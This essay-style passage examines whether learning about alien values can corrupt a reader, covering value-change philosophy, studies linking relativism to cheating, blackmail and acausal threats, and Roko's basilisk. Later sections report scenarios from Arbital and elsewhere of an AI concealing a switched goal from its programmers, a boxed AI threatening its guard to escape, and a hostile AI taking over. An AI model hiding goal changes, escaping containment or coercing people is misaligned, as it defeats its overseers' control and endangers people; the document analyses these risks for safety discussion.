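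He then gets the same offer again. Suppose Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% of his original reluctance but no further. He reaches that limit after five pills, but by then he cares a little less about peace than he did at the start, and he doesn't see why 90% would be so terrible. If every version of Gandhi is willing to lose another five points, twenty versions in a row each take five pills, and the last one ends up with a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

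Each Gandhi approves of the next few steps, yet the first would have been appalled by the last. The slide depends on later Gandhis tolerating as much further change as the earlier ones did. If each was willing to lose only half as much as the one before, the losses would be 5, 2.5, 1.25 percentage points and so on, and he would never fall below 90%. So small steps don't always lead to disaster, but they do if the change also weakens whatever would have made him stop.

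The post suggests that Gandhi commit himself in advance. He could give his most treasured possessions to a friend, who promises to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The limit of five is somewhat arbitrary, but once set, it gives his later selves something to stick to. The Gandhi at 95% would love to move the line to 90%, and the arrangement is meant to prevent that.

Our reader could do something similar if she worried about a long book on an alien species. She might agree to read three chapters, talk to a sister who hasn't read the book, and stop if her sister thinks she has become strangely cold about her friends. This would be harder for her than for Gandhi, who can count pills and knows exactly what each one does. She would have to rely on her sister to notice a change that she might see as an improvement.

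### Choosing on behalf of a changed self

Pettigrew thinks a choice should rest on both the earlier and the later values. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he writes that he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of them all. He does this by taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome.

Aneri, for example, is deciding between the police and a job in conservation. Suppose she now rates the conservation job at 7 and police work at 3, but would rate police work at 8 once she had got used to it. (The numbers are invented.) If she chooses conservation, her values don't change, so her present and future selves both give it a 7. If she chooses the police, her present self gives it a 3 and her future self an 8, which averages 5.5 if the two count equally. She should choose conservation unless she gives her future self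 more than 80% of the weight.

Similarly, our reader would have to consider how much she would enjoy a life of paperclips if she became a paperclip lover. If that future self cared intensely enough, the average might favour conversion, which seems absurd. She could avoid this by giving very little weight to a self so unlike her, but she would need to justify that weight. It is also unclear how to compare the two selves on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul questions whether such comparisons make sense and objects that Pettigrew's approach treats a person's future selves like other people.

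Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), imagines someone who would prefer to be single if he married and would prefer to be married if he stayed single. Bykvist concludes that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how he would have felt about it if he had never led it. This seems sensible about marriage, but it implies that if our reader would be happier with her paperclips than she is now, letting herself be converted would be in her own interest.

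One reply is that she wouldn't be there to enjoy it. Derek Parfit described a young Russian with socialist ideals who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. Many people seem to share some of this feeling, since studies have found that they regard moral character as especially central to who someone is. If our reader agrees with the Russian, the contentment of a paperclip lover with her name benefits her no more than a stranger's would. But this is implausible for small changes, since Giang will still exist after he learns to enjoy a joke.

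Pettigrew and Bykvist also ask mainly what would be good for the person who changes. But a change of values can harm other people even if it suits that person perfectly. Gandhi objected to becoming a murderer because of his victims, not because he would dislike it.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard pays more attention to how people acquire new values. A student who finds symphonies boring might take a music class because she suspects she is missing something. She has only a rough idea of what is good about them, since she would have to appreciate the music to know exactly, but her idea improves as she listens and practises. Callard argues that people can acquire a value rationally even though they don't fully grasp it when they start. Giang resembles this student, whereas Gandhi takes his pills for the money and they don't help him see anything.

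Our reader could aspire to an alien value if she suspected that the aliens had noticed something good that humans miss. It is hard to see how she could suspect this about paperclips. But aspiration can go badly wrong. A lonely man who joins a cult may sense that his life lacks something, trust the leader to show him what it is and work hard to learn. To him, this may feel much as the music class feels to a student.

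### Telling corruption from moral learning

Asking someone afterwards isn't enough to show that a change was an improvement, and Pettigrew thinks that requiring her approval both before and after fails too. Another of his characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel and will regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the novel would disappoint her by those standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she'll keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them and wish she had written it. The test also wouldn't count the slaveholder's change of heart as an improvement, because he approves of it only afterwards.

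A better test is whether the earlier self would endorse the process without knowing where it leads. The slaveholder would hate the result, but he might agree that a man should hear honest testimony from people whose lives he controls, check it and take his time. He settles disputes with his neighbours in much the same way. Nobody would agree that taking pills for money is a good way to find out how much killing matters. But Gandhi did accept each pill, so someone has to ask the original Gandhi about the whole series.

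The hard case for this test is what the Alignment Research Center memo calls a trap, a value system that a person is likely to adopt permanently just by considering it. Our reader might sincerely endorse giving every value system a fair hearing, and giving a trap a fair hearing would probably convert her. She could add that the process mustn't convert people regardless of whether the values are good. That is the right condition, but to apply it she would already have to know which values are good.

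Another test is whether she can explain the change by pointing to something she learned. The slaveholder can say that he hadn't realised how much the people he owned suffered when he sold their children. His earlier self could have understood that this mattered, even if he preferred not to think about it. A convert to paperclips couldn't give an explanation like this, but often new parents can't either. They may have known all the relevant facts about babies beforehand, and they love the child because it is theirs, so this test alone would wrongly count their love as corruption.

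Perhaps a change is corrupting when the person can no longer understand what she used to care about. A new father can usually still see why his friends like their quiet evenings, while some converts can't say why they valued their old lives. However, the maximizer could understand human values extremely well. A convert to its values might likewise explain very well why she used to love her friends, even as she melted down their cars, so this test could miss a corrupting change.

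The paperclip case is easy because the tests mostly give the same result. Suppose our reader spends five years with a social species that raises its young in common. She chose to go, she heard from critics as well as admirers, and she comes home convinced that it is unfair to favour her own son over other children. Before she left, she could have followed every step of the argument for this view. She now gives her son no more time than she gives his classmates, and he misses her, even if her new view is correct.

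## Experiments on exposure to other moral outlooks

Psychologists don't seem to have tested how reading about a paperclip maximizer affects people. But they have studied people who read that morality is relative, and people who have lived abroad among people with different customs. Several of these studies report that such exposure makes people more willing to cheat. If so, someone who reads about the maximizer might also come to see morality as relative and become a little less honest, even without adopting its goal.

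### Reading that morality is relative

Rai and Holyoak (2013), in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, ran two experiments. In the first, one group read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, another read an absolutist argument against it, and a third served as a control. All participants could then cheat to improve their odds in a raffle. Those who had read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat than either other group.

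This result is hard to interpret because the relativist argument was also a defense of a practice that most participants probably found horrifying, and cheating in a raffle may have seemed trivial by comparison. The second experiment avoided this problem because participants read only a definition of morality, in relativist or absolutist terms, before saying how willing they would be to commit petty theft. Those who read the absolutist definition were less willing than both those who read the relativist one and a control group. Absolutism therefore seems to have made people more honest, but this doesn't show that relativism made anyone less honest.

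*Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) reports the same pattern in charitable giving. A street canvasser in Boston asked 138 passers-by to support a charity for poor children. He first asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong, wherever you come from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The first question doubled the share of people who gave, compared with those asked neither question. The second made no detectable difference.

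Young and Durwin then asked 191 people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the question about objective right and wrong, $7.32 after a question suggesting that each person must discover their own moral truths, and $6.17 after a question about online surveys. The highest and lowest averages differ by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. But the money was hypothetical, and the question about objective right and wrong didn't make people more likely to give something. About 80% of that group offered more than zero, compared with 90% of each of the other groups, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

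These experiments are mildly reassuring about our reader, since being reminded that morality might be relative didn't make people less generous than usual. However, the street experiment had only about 45 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest drop in generosity. Nearly everyone agreed with whichever question they got, so many people presumably accept something of both views. The questions brought a belief to mind for only a few minutes, and neither experiment tested what happens when someone loses a belief she has relied on for years, as our reader might.

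### Living among people with other values

*The Dark Side of Going Abroad* (Lu, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2017) contains the largest set of studies. It proposes that people who have seen many moral codes come to think that morality is relative, and then feel freer to break its rules. It predicts that the number of countries a person has been to matters more than the time spent in any one of them, since someone who knows only one foreign code has less reason to generalise.

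| Study | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 French-speaking high-school students | Claiming to have solved an impossible anagram, before going abroad and after 6 and 12 months there | 30.1%, 46.1% and 47.7% cheated |
| 2 | 171 students at a US university | Die roll they reported, after writing about a day abroad, a day at home or a supermarket trip | Averages of 5.25, 4.55 and 4.62 |
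| 3 | 611 French-speaking adults | Quiz answers they let a supposedly faulty program reveal | About 4% more for each country visited |
| 4 | 551 business students | Willingness to use dishonest negotiating tactics, on a 7-point scale | 0.06 points higher for each country lived in |
| 5 | 154 online workers | Claiming to have solved an impossible anagram, after writing about several countries or one | 26.8% against 12.2% cheated |
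| 6 | 199 online workers | Agreement with relativism, on a 7-point scale | 0.06 points higher for each country visited |
| 7 | 202 business students | Agreement with relativism, and willingness to use dishonest tactics | 0.11 and 0.07 points higher for each country lived in |
| 8 | 117 students and others at a US university | Puzzles they falsely claimed to have solved, after writing about several countries or one | Averages of 1.77 and 0.38 |

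In the first study, which looks the most alarming, a sixth of the students seem to have started cheating after they went abroad. Lu and colleagues describe no comparison group of students who stayed at home, so the increase may have had other causes. The students were getting older and living away from their parents. They had also done the same task before, and some may have worked out that nobody checked the answers. Only 49 students completed all three rounds, though cheating rose among them as well.

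The three writing experiments (Studies 2, 5 and 8) are better evidence of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned a topic. In Study 2, participants earned a dollar for each point they reported rolling on a die. People who wrote about a supermarket reported an average above the 3.5 expected from a fair die, so even they seem to have exaggerated. People who wrote about a day abroad exaggerated more, by a little over half a standard deviation. Studies 5 and 8 compared writing about several foreign countries with writing about one. They suggest that thinking about several leads to more cheating, but they can't show that thinking about one increases cheating, because everyone wrote about foreign travel.

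Relativism is the part of the theory that matters most for our reader, who might become a relativist from reading about alien values without travelling. The evidence for its role is weak. In Study 8, people who wrote about several countries averaged 5.08 out of 7 on relativism, compared with 4.79 for those who wrote about one. A gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time if the writing made no difference. Lu and colleagues also measured relativism after the chance to cheat, so some people may have cheated first and then called moral rules relative to justify it. Study 7 didn't have that problem, but it only found that well-travelled students tended to be both more relativist and more willing to mislead people in negotiations, and something else about them could explain both.

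The differences between people are also small. In Study 4, the number of countries someone had lived in accounted for about 2% of the variation in willingness to use dishonest tactics. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their effects "were not large" but argue that finding them in eight studies with such different people and measures is impressive. The psychology writer Alex Fradera thinks the consequences for well-travelled people are unlikely to be drastic. Lu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that foreign experience makes people more creative, more trusting and less prejudiced, so travel might do more good than harm even if they are right that it increases cheating.

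### Who collected the data, and what they measured

Francesca Gino co-wrote the study of foreign experience with five others. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #52*, a web page, lists her co-authors' answers about whether she was involved in collecting the data. Two answered yes for Study 2, and two didn't know. For each of the other seven studies, three answered no and one didn't know. In a message dated September 2023, Jackson Lu wrote that Gino "might have collected data for Study 2" and that other authors had conducted the rest. He added that other researchers had since replicated the findings conceptually, by testing the same idea with different methods. The page does not assess whether the data are sound. Only one of the four who answered thought data for reproducing Study 2 were available, and he said that nobody had posted them.

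Study 2 is the only experiment in the set that compared thinking about a foreign country with thinking about home. If readers set it aside, the remaining studies would still suggest that breadth of experience is associated with cheating, but they would provide much less evidence about whether a single encounter with another way of life has any effect.

In *3 Obstacles For Research About Cheating & Morality*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd raises a different worry, that because several of the studies were open only to people who had been abroad, someone who wanted the payment could have lied about having travelled. The studies might then show only that people who lie also cheat. This would be a serious problem if one group contained more liars than another. But in the writing experiments, which required previous travel, chance should have spread the liars fairly evenly between the groups.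 The students in Study 1 went abroad on an organised programme, so they are unlikely to have invented the trip.

Byrd's criticism of how the researchers measured relativism is stronger. They adapted six items from an older questionnaire and quote only one, "Moral rules are relative rather than absolute", which isn't among the originals. Several of the original items measure something other than relativism. One is the statement that whether a lie is moral depends on the circumstances. A woman who would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding would agree with that, yet she might think that people in every culture should do the same. So someone could score higher after living abroad because she had learned to pay more attention to circumstances, which isn't obviously a harm.

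### Meeting people and reading about them

*Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* (2025) separates passive exposure to foreign cultures, such as watching foreign films or reading books about people elsewhere, from interaction, such as talking to foreigners and sharing feelings with them. The two usually occur together. An online survey asked 139 people in China about both, and about how acceptable they found 12 acts such as tax fraud and cheating in a test. People who interacted more tended to judge the acts somewhat less wrong (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). For passive exposure, the correlation was 0.04, which is practically zero.

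Our reader's situation is much closer to passive exposure, so this is the most encouraging result for her, but it comes from only one survey of 139 people. The true correlation for exposure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.21, so a weak effect might still exist. Lenient people might also seek out foreigners, though a further experiment in the paper, which asked people to recall different kinds of experience, supports the idea that interaction makes people more lenient. Another study found the link only among people who already thought flexibly about morality.

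The paper's first study is less useful. It followed 43 Chinese students on two-week visits abroad, and the paper reports that they became more lenient by about half a standard deviation. But the study had no comparison group, and the paper gives the same average score, 8.03, before and after the trip, which can't be right if the scores fell.

This fits the earlier suspicion that a researcher who lived among aliens for ten years would be at more risk than someone who read her book. It fits less well with the claim that breadth matters and depth doesn't. Lu and colleagues themselves suspect that people need a minimum depth of contact, and that very short trips, even to many countries, are unlikely to change anyone's view of morality.

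### Reading against free will

In many of these experiments, people read or write something for a few minutes and then get a chance to behave badly. The best-known ones tried to weaken people's belief in free will, and later researchers have had great trouble reproducing their results.

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, gave 30 people a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read a passage arguing against free will, and the rest read one about consciousness that didn't mention free will. All of them then did mental arithmetic on a computer that, they were told, would show the answers unless they pressed the space bar. Those who read the passage against free will cheated more, by 0.88 standard deviations, a very large effect for a page of reading. In a second experiment with 122 people, those who read statements against free will paid themselves more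 after marking their own tests.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, tried to repeat this online in five studies, four of which they registered in advance. Three of the studies, with 1,533 participants in total, measured cheating. Participants took a 15-question test, saw the answers and reported their own scores. In all three, those who had read arguments against free will claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the control group, averaging 9.52 against 10.34, 9.78 against 10.08, and 9.88 against 10.11. None of these differences was statistically significant.

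The reading also had little effect on what people believed. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found no fall in belief in free will in their first three studies. In the two largest, belief fell by about 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations after people spent 15 minutes on statements such as "Science has demonstrated that free will is an illusion". The original researchers had reported a fall of 1.46 standard deviations. So the new studies don't show how people would behave if they really stopped believing in free will, but they do suggest that a short text rarely makes people stop.

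The evidence that moral reminders affect behavior is no stronger. In one much-cited experiment, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than people who recalled books they had read at school. Other laboratories repeated the experiment, with 4,674 people in the main analysis, and the reminder had no observable effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

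These failures are a good reason to expect that the true effects are smaller than the published ones, and perhaps zero. Small experiments can usually detect only large effects, and journals prefer to publish those that find an effect. The failures don't refute Rai and Holyoak or the Boston canvasser, who used different texts and measures.

### Learning about selfish agents

Economics students are closer to our reader's position than travellers are, because they spend months learning to predict an imaginary agent that cares only about its own gains. The question is whether they start to resemble that agent.

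The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan argued in 1993 that studying economics might make people less cooperative. They had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, against about 39% of other students. This difference doesn't show that the teaching was responsible, because selfish people may be more likely to choose economics.

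Daniele Girardi and colleagues later tried to separate the two explanations. They measured students' generosity before and after intermediate microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those among students taking a course in another subject. They found no discernible effect on how self-interested the students were, or on how self-interested they thought other people were. Most of the students had presumably studied some economics already, so an introductory course might have changed them earlier. But a term of working out what a selfish agent would do seems to have left them about as generous as before, which is some evidence that people can model a value system without adopting it, even when everybody shares those values to some extent.

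### From human values to paperclips

None of these researchers gave participants a description of non-human goals, so applying their results to the maximizer takes some guesswork. The participants read about or met human beings, whose customs they could adopt, so an account of the maximizer might well affect people less. Our reader would also have to reach relativism by herself, whereas Rai and Holyoak's participants read an explicit argument for it. On the other hand, a book describing hundreds of possible minds would offer more variety than any amount of travel, and Lu and colleagues think variety causes the harm.

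The experiments also measure only one kind of harm. A student who cheats to win an iPad already wanted the iPad, but she may now mind cheating less. That resembles our reader holding her values more loosely. Apart from the work on economics students, these studies provide almost no evidence on whether exposure could lead her to care about something new.

Conversion could also be too rare for such studies to detect. With the invented numbers used earlier, a 0.4% chance of conversion was enough to make learning a mistake for a reader with little use for the knowledge. At that rate, a group of 50 readers would contain no converts about four times out of five, and even a group of 491, the size of the largest in the free will studies, would contain none about one time in seven. Even if a group did include a convert, its average would barely change.

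A direct test of the milder harm would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group an accurate account of a paperclip maximizer and the other an equally long account of something with no goals, such as a glacier. They could ask both groups how confident they were in their own values and give them a chance to cheat, then ask again a month later. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated that a two-group experiment needs about 858 people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The three writing experiments on foreign travel had 171, 154 and 117 participants.

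## Threats from minds that one models

A further kind of harm leaves our reader's values unchanged, so experiments on honesty can't detect it. If she knows what another agent wants and what it would do to get it, that agent may be able to use what she cares about to put pressure on her. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows.

### Ordinary blackmail

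Suppose a paperclip maximizer has moved in next door and wants our reader's steel. It writes to say that it will burn down her barn unless she hands the steel over. The steel is worth 10 to the maximizer, and burning the barn would cost it 2 in fuel. If it always carries out its threats, and *q* is the chance that she yields, it expects to gain

10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2

The threat therefore pays only if the chance of her yielding is more than one in six.

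If she never hears of the threat, she can't yield to it, so *q* is zero and the maximizer would lose 2 by burning the barn. The same is true if she has a firm policy of refusing. But these defences work only if the maximizer knows about them. She may still lose the barn if she throws the letter away unread but the maximizer thinks she read it, or if she keeps her policy of refusing secret.

Refusing can also lead to large losses. Suppose the steel is worth 10 to her and the barn is worth 30. Once the letter has arrived, she would lose less by yielding, but her policy also affects how many letters she gets. If she is known to yield, she loses 10 to every blackmailer, and if she is known to refuse, she loses 30 to every blackmailer who tries anyway. Refusing is better as long as it reduces the number of blackmailers to less than a third of what it would be if she yielded.

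The reader doesn't strictly have to refuse every time. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky discusses a game in which two players split $10 and both get nothing if they can't agree. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so the demand gains nothing. The reader could likewise yield slightly less than one time in six, and the maximizer would still expect to lose by threatening her.

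To refuse threats without also refusing good bargains, she has to tell the two apart. If the maximizer offers to clear their shared stream in return for steel, that is a trade. If it says it will dam the stream unless she pays, that looks like a threat, but perhaps it was going to build the dam anyway to power a paperclip factory and is only asking for compensation for not building it. She can't tell which it is without knowing something about what the maximizer wants, so knowing its values protects her here.

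### Threats without a message

In ordinary blackmail, a letter from a neighbour exposes its reader to the threat even if she knows nothing else about the neighbour. Knowing the neighbour's values matters more when no letter arrives. An *acausal threat* reaches its target only because the target reasons about the threatener. The target works out what the threatener wants, what it would demand and what it would do if she refused, and then feels pressure to comply.

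The idea comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the economics students played, in which each player earns more by defecting, or betraying the other. But if a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same choice, so cooperating seems better.

An agent who follows causal decision theory still defects, because she considers only what her choice will cause, and it doesn't cause her copy's choice. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, two players cooperate if both follow the theory and both know this. The Slate Star Codex blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (1 April 2018) describes how two people in separate rooms could cooperate by simulating each other's brains. Neither needs to trust the other, because each can see what the other will do. People call this acausal trade because no information leaves either room.

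A threat could work the same way. In the wiki entry's example, Alice has an exact copy of the program for Bob, an agent who doesn't exist yet. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice can read this in the program, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never sent her a message. If Bob follows causal decision theory, she can ignore him, because by the time he exists she has already made her choice and punishing her can't change it. But if he follows a theory like Yudkowsky's, he may treat his choice as linked to hers, because she made hers by working through a copy of his program.

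### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might threaten people in this way. He imagined a benevolent AI that pursued the goals humanity would have after moral progress. It would want to exist as soon as possible, and people would do more to bring this about if they expected it to punish anyone who knew about risks to human survival but gave less than all their spare income to reducing them. So the AI might commit itself to punishing such people. Roko thought it would especially target those who had considered this argument, because they were the most able to predict what it would do. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put people in danger.

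In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) points out that Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build such an AI, although journalists later described it as an attempt to get people to help build one. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

Roko's AI, whose values aren't alien, is dangerous because of how it makes decisions. A paperclip maximizer that made decisions the same way could threaten people to get more paperclips. So our reader can't tell just from a description of an agent's final goals whether it would threaten her.

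For the threat to work on her, all of these would have to be true:

- The AI will exist, or she thinks it likely enough that it will.
- The AI treats its decision to punish her as linked to her decision, which she made long before.
- She can predict the AI well enough to tell whether it would really punish her or is only bluffing.
- The AI knows enough about her to know that she made this prediction.
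- She is the kind of person who gives in.

The second assumption fails if the AI follows causal decision theory, which the wiki entry describes as the most popular theory among decision theorists. The AI would already exist, so punishing anyone for having been slow to build it would waste resources.

People who reject causal decision theory still have good reason to doubt the third assumption. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that our reader yields if the AI really would punish her, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that she yields if it wouldn't. With the same payoffs as before, the AI gains by being the kind that punishes only if

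10(q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>) > 2(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)

If she can read its program perfectly, she never yields to a bluff, so *q*<sub>0</sub> is zero. The AI then gains from the threat on average if the chance of her yielding is more than one in six, as in ordinary blackmail. But if she can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> are equal, and the AI gains nothing by punishing her. Even if she is so frightened that she yields half the time, the AI gets that benefit whether or not it punishes her when she refuses. Punishing her would leave it worse off by an average of 1, so her fear doesn't give it a reason to carry out the threat.

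Yudkowsky objected in 2014 that an AI would much prefer to have people believe in the threat without having to carry it out. He also thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be. In 2010, he had argued that a sensible agent would accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail.

Our reader would also have to choose which AI to obey. She can imagine one that punishes people for not helping to build it, but she can just as easily imagine a rival that punishes people for helping the first. Unless she has evidence about which is more likely to exist, she has no reason to give in to either. Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point about rival gods.

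These objections seem strong enough to reject Roko's argument, but they don't prove that every acausal threat would fail. According to the wiki entry, nobody has formally shown that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's give in to blackmail, or worked out how to define a situation in which agents trade but never blackmail each other. Two AIs that could read each other's programs might satisfy assumptions that a human can't.

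### What happened to people who heard the argument

Yudkowsky responded to the post by calling Roko an idiot, deleting it and banning the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some other version of the argument might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. The ban made the argument famous, and in 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Bensinger says other LessWrong users had promptly rejected the argument, although the ban made it hard for them to say so.

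Some people do seem to have suffered from learning about the basilisk. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had terrible nightmares about the idea. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger, had been preoccupied with it and had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. These two cases, one of them second-hand, don't show how often the idea frightens people or whether those people would have been anxious anyway.

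If the argument is wrong, people who fear the basilisk believe something false, and Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information. But it is true that Roko made the argument, and learning this could lead someone to the false belief, much as learning what his scripture says could lead Bob to drink sea water. Hearing about the argument might also prepare people for similar threats. One commenter on Bensinger's post suggested that an AI locked in a computer could threaten to create and torture simulations of its guard unless he let it out. A guard who had already thought about such threats would be harder to panic.

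### AI systems that model distant minds

A human may be unable to predict a superintelligence in enough detail for an acausal threat to work, but an advanced AI might manage it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, warns developers not to let an AI model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences unless they are extremely confident that it is safe. It lists four dangers:

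- The AI could simulate a hostile superintelligence so fully that the simulated mind found a way to escape.
- The AI could decide that it was probably living in a simulation, and that the real causes of its experiences were whatever a distant superintelligence wanted them to be.
- The AI could predict that a paperclip maximizer would do something very bad unless the AI changed its own goal to making paperclips and hid this from its programmers.
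- The AI could simulate alien people in such detail that they had minds of their own. The page calls this "mindcrime", presumably because the AI might make them suffer or delete them.

In the third danger, a threat changes the AI's values. The AI would come to want paperclips because it feared what would happen otherwise, not because it saw anything good in them. The fourth danger is to the simulated people, not to the AI that learned about them.

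Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the second danger in more detail. Suppose programmers build an AI to do what they want, and it identifies them as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs, say, 999 copies of this AI and feeds each one fake keystrokes. The AI on Earth can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it may conclude there is a 99.9% chance that the superintelligence is causing its keystrokes, and therefore do what the superintelligence wants. The superintelligence would save effort if it could get the AI to believe in the copies without running any. In either case, the attack works only because the AI on Earth has thought about distant superintelligences.

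This page recommends building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. This would be difficult, because a curious AI would naturally wonder about them, for instance when it tried to explain why humans have never found any. Yudkowsky is the page's first-named editor. He was probably also the main author of the page about the four dangers, since he defended it in its comments.

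Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He made three objections. First, the danger would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that asking an AI to speculate about aliens was a much better way to get a powerful AI than anything else developers were doing. Second, an AI with that much computing power would be thinking about how to think, so the important question would be whether it could judge its own weaknesses accurately, a problem developers would have to solve anyway. Third, people who raise concerns that sound crazy need especially good arguments for them. Otherwise, AI researchers will stop listening when someone raises a real danger that also sounds crazy.

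Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of an AI that developers had deliberately restrained. Such an AI might have enormous computing power but use only a fraction of it because its goals were limited. If it simulated a hostile mind without such limits, the simulation might be more dangerous than the AI running it, even though it was smaller. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this example if he wanted to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

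Christiano's second objection is persuasive for an AI that can examine its own reasoning, but Yudkowsky's restrained AI might not be allowed to do that. In the comments on the simulation attack, Christiano also doubted that developers could stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans had already imagined. One commenter suggested that an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should learn from its mistakes and stop expecting to be in one. The reply was that the belief might not be a mistake. If a distant superintelligence really ran a million copies of the AI, nearly every AI that believed it was a copy would be right.

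Nobody in this debate reports an experiment. The danger depends on how detailed the AI's model of the other mind is. Neither an AI nor a person simulates a superintelligence just by reading that a maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible. Even according to the page about the four dangers, the scenario isn't dangerous for an agent that can't model a dangerous mind or consider the relevant decision theories.

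### Messages from space

Extraterrestrials could threaten humans more directly by sending a message. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) distinguishes the harm a message could do through its meaning from the harm it could do when run on a computer. A message saying that the Sun will explode tomorrow could cause panic whether or not it was true, and a longer text might demoralise people. But a simple picture or plain text can be printed on paper, where it can't infect a computer.

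A more complex message might need a computer to decompress or display it, which could mean running alien code. Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an AI, which scientists run in a sealed computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still offer a guard a cure for his daughter's cancer in return for a small favour. They conclude that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe, and that people unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy it. But they think the risk is very small and the possible benefits very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

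A description of what the aliens value could fit on a printed page, so it wouldn't pose the technical danger. It could still upset people or help the senders make a threat, but senders who can transmit messages don't need humans to work out the threat on their own.

### Cooperation with distant agents

Knowing what another agent wants also makes cooperation possible. If our reader has a heap of scrap steel that is worth 1 to her and 10 to the maximizer, they can both gain from a sale. If she refused to learn about the maximizer for fear of blackmail, she would never find this out. Slate Star Codex describes a proposed kind of trade between superintelligences, called a values handshake, and introduces it with an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips.

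The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that people could cooperate even with agents they will never meet. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, though it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains many distant agents who reason much as we do. When our reader decides to help agents with other values, that is evidence that some of them will help her.

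Suppose someone can give up 1 unit of value to produce something worth 3 to a distant alien, and the alien can do the same for her. If her decision to help raises the probability that the alien helps too by more than about 33 percentage points, she should expect to gain. For example, if the probability is 20% when she doesn't help and 60% when she does, helping raises her expected benefit by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 she gives up. On causal decision theory she shouldn't help, because she can't affect whether the alien helps. Even someone who rejects that theory might think that an alien with such different values is too unlike her for her decision to be much evidence of what it will decide. Her decision is probably even weaker evidence of what a distant paperclip maximizer will do, since its mind would be less like hers than an evolved alien's.

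To cooperate in this way, she needs some idea of what distant agents want. Suppose she cares about reducing suffering and also has a detailed picture of a good future. If ten times as many distant agents share her concern about suffering as share her picture of the future, but each agent in the first group is half as likely as one in the second to decide as she does, the argument implies that she should give five times as much weight to reducing suffering.

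This is one reason some researchers want to study what aliens are likely to value. Another is that AIs descended from humans might meet alien AIs, and it would help to know whether the alien AIs cared about avoiding suffering in a conflict. Knowing what aliens are likely to value would also help researchers judge how bad it would be if aliens settled the regions of space that humans could have reached. A sceptic might reply that an AI capable of meeting aliens would predict their values much better than humans can, so there is no need to study the question now.

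For someone who wants to cooperate in this way, knowing a distant alien's values may be useful, but finding out what it has done may be harmful. If our reader learned for certain that the alien had refused to help her, her own decision would no longer be evidence about what it did, and she would lose her reason to help.

Humans might use such reasoning to influence a hostile AI. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses whether simulation arguments or acausal trade could persuade an AI that had taken over the world to leave people alive. It traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued against the idea, saying that decision theory won't save us.

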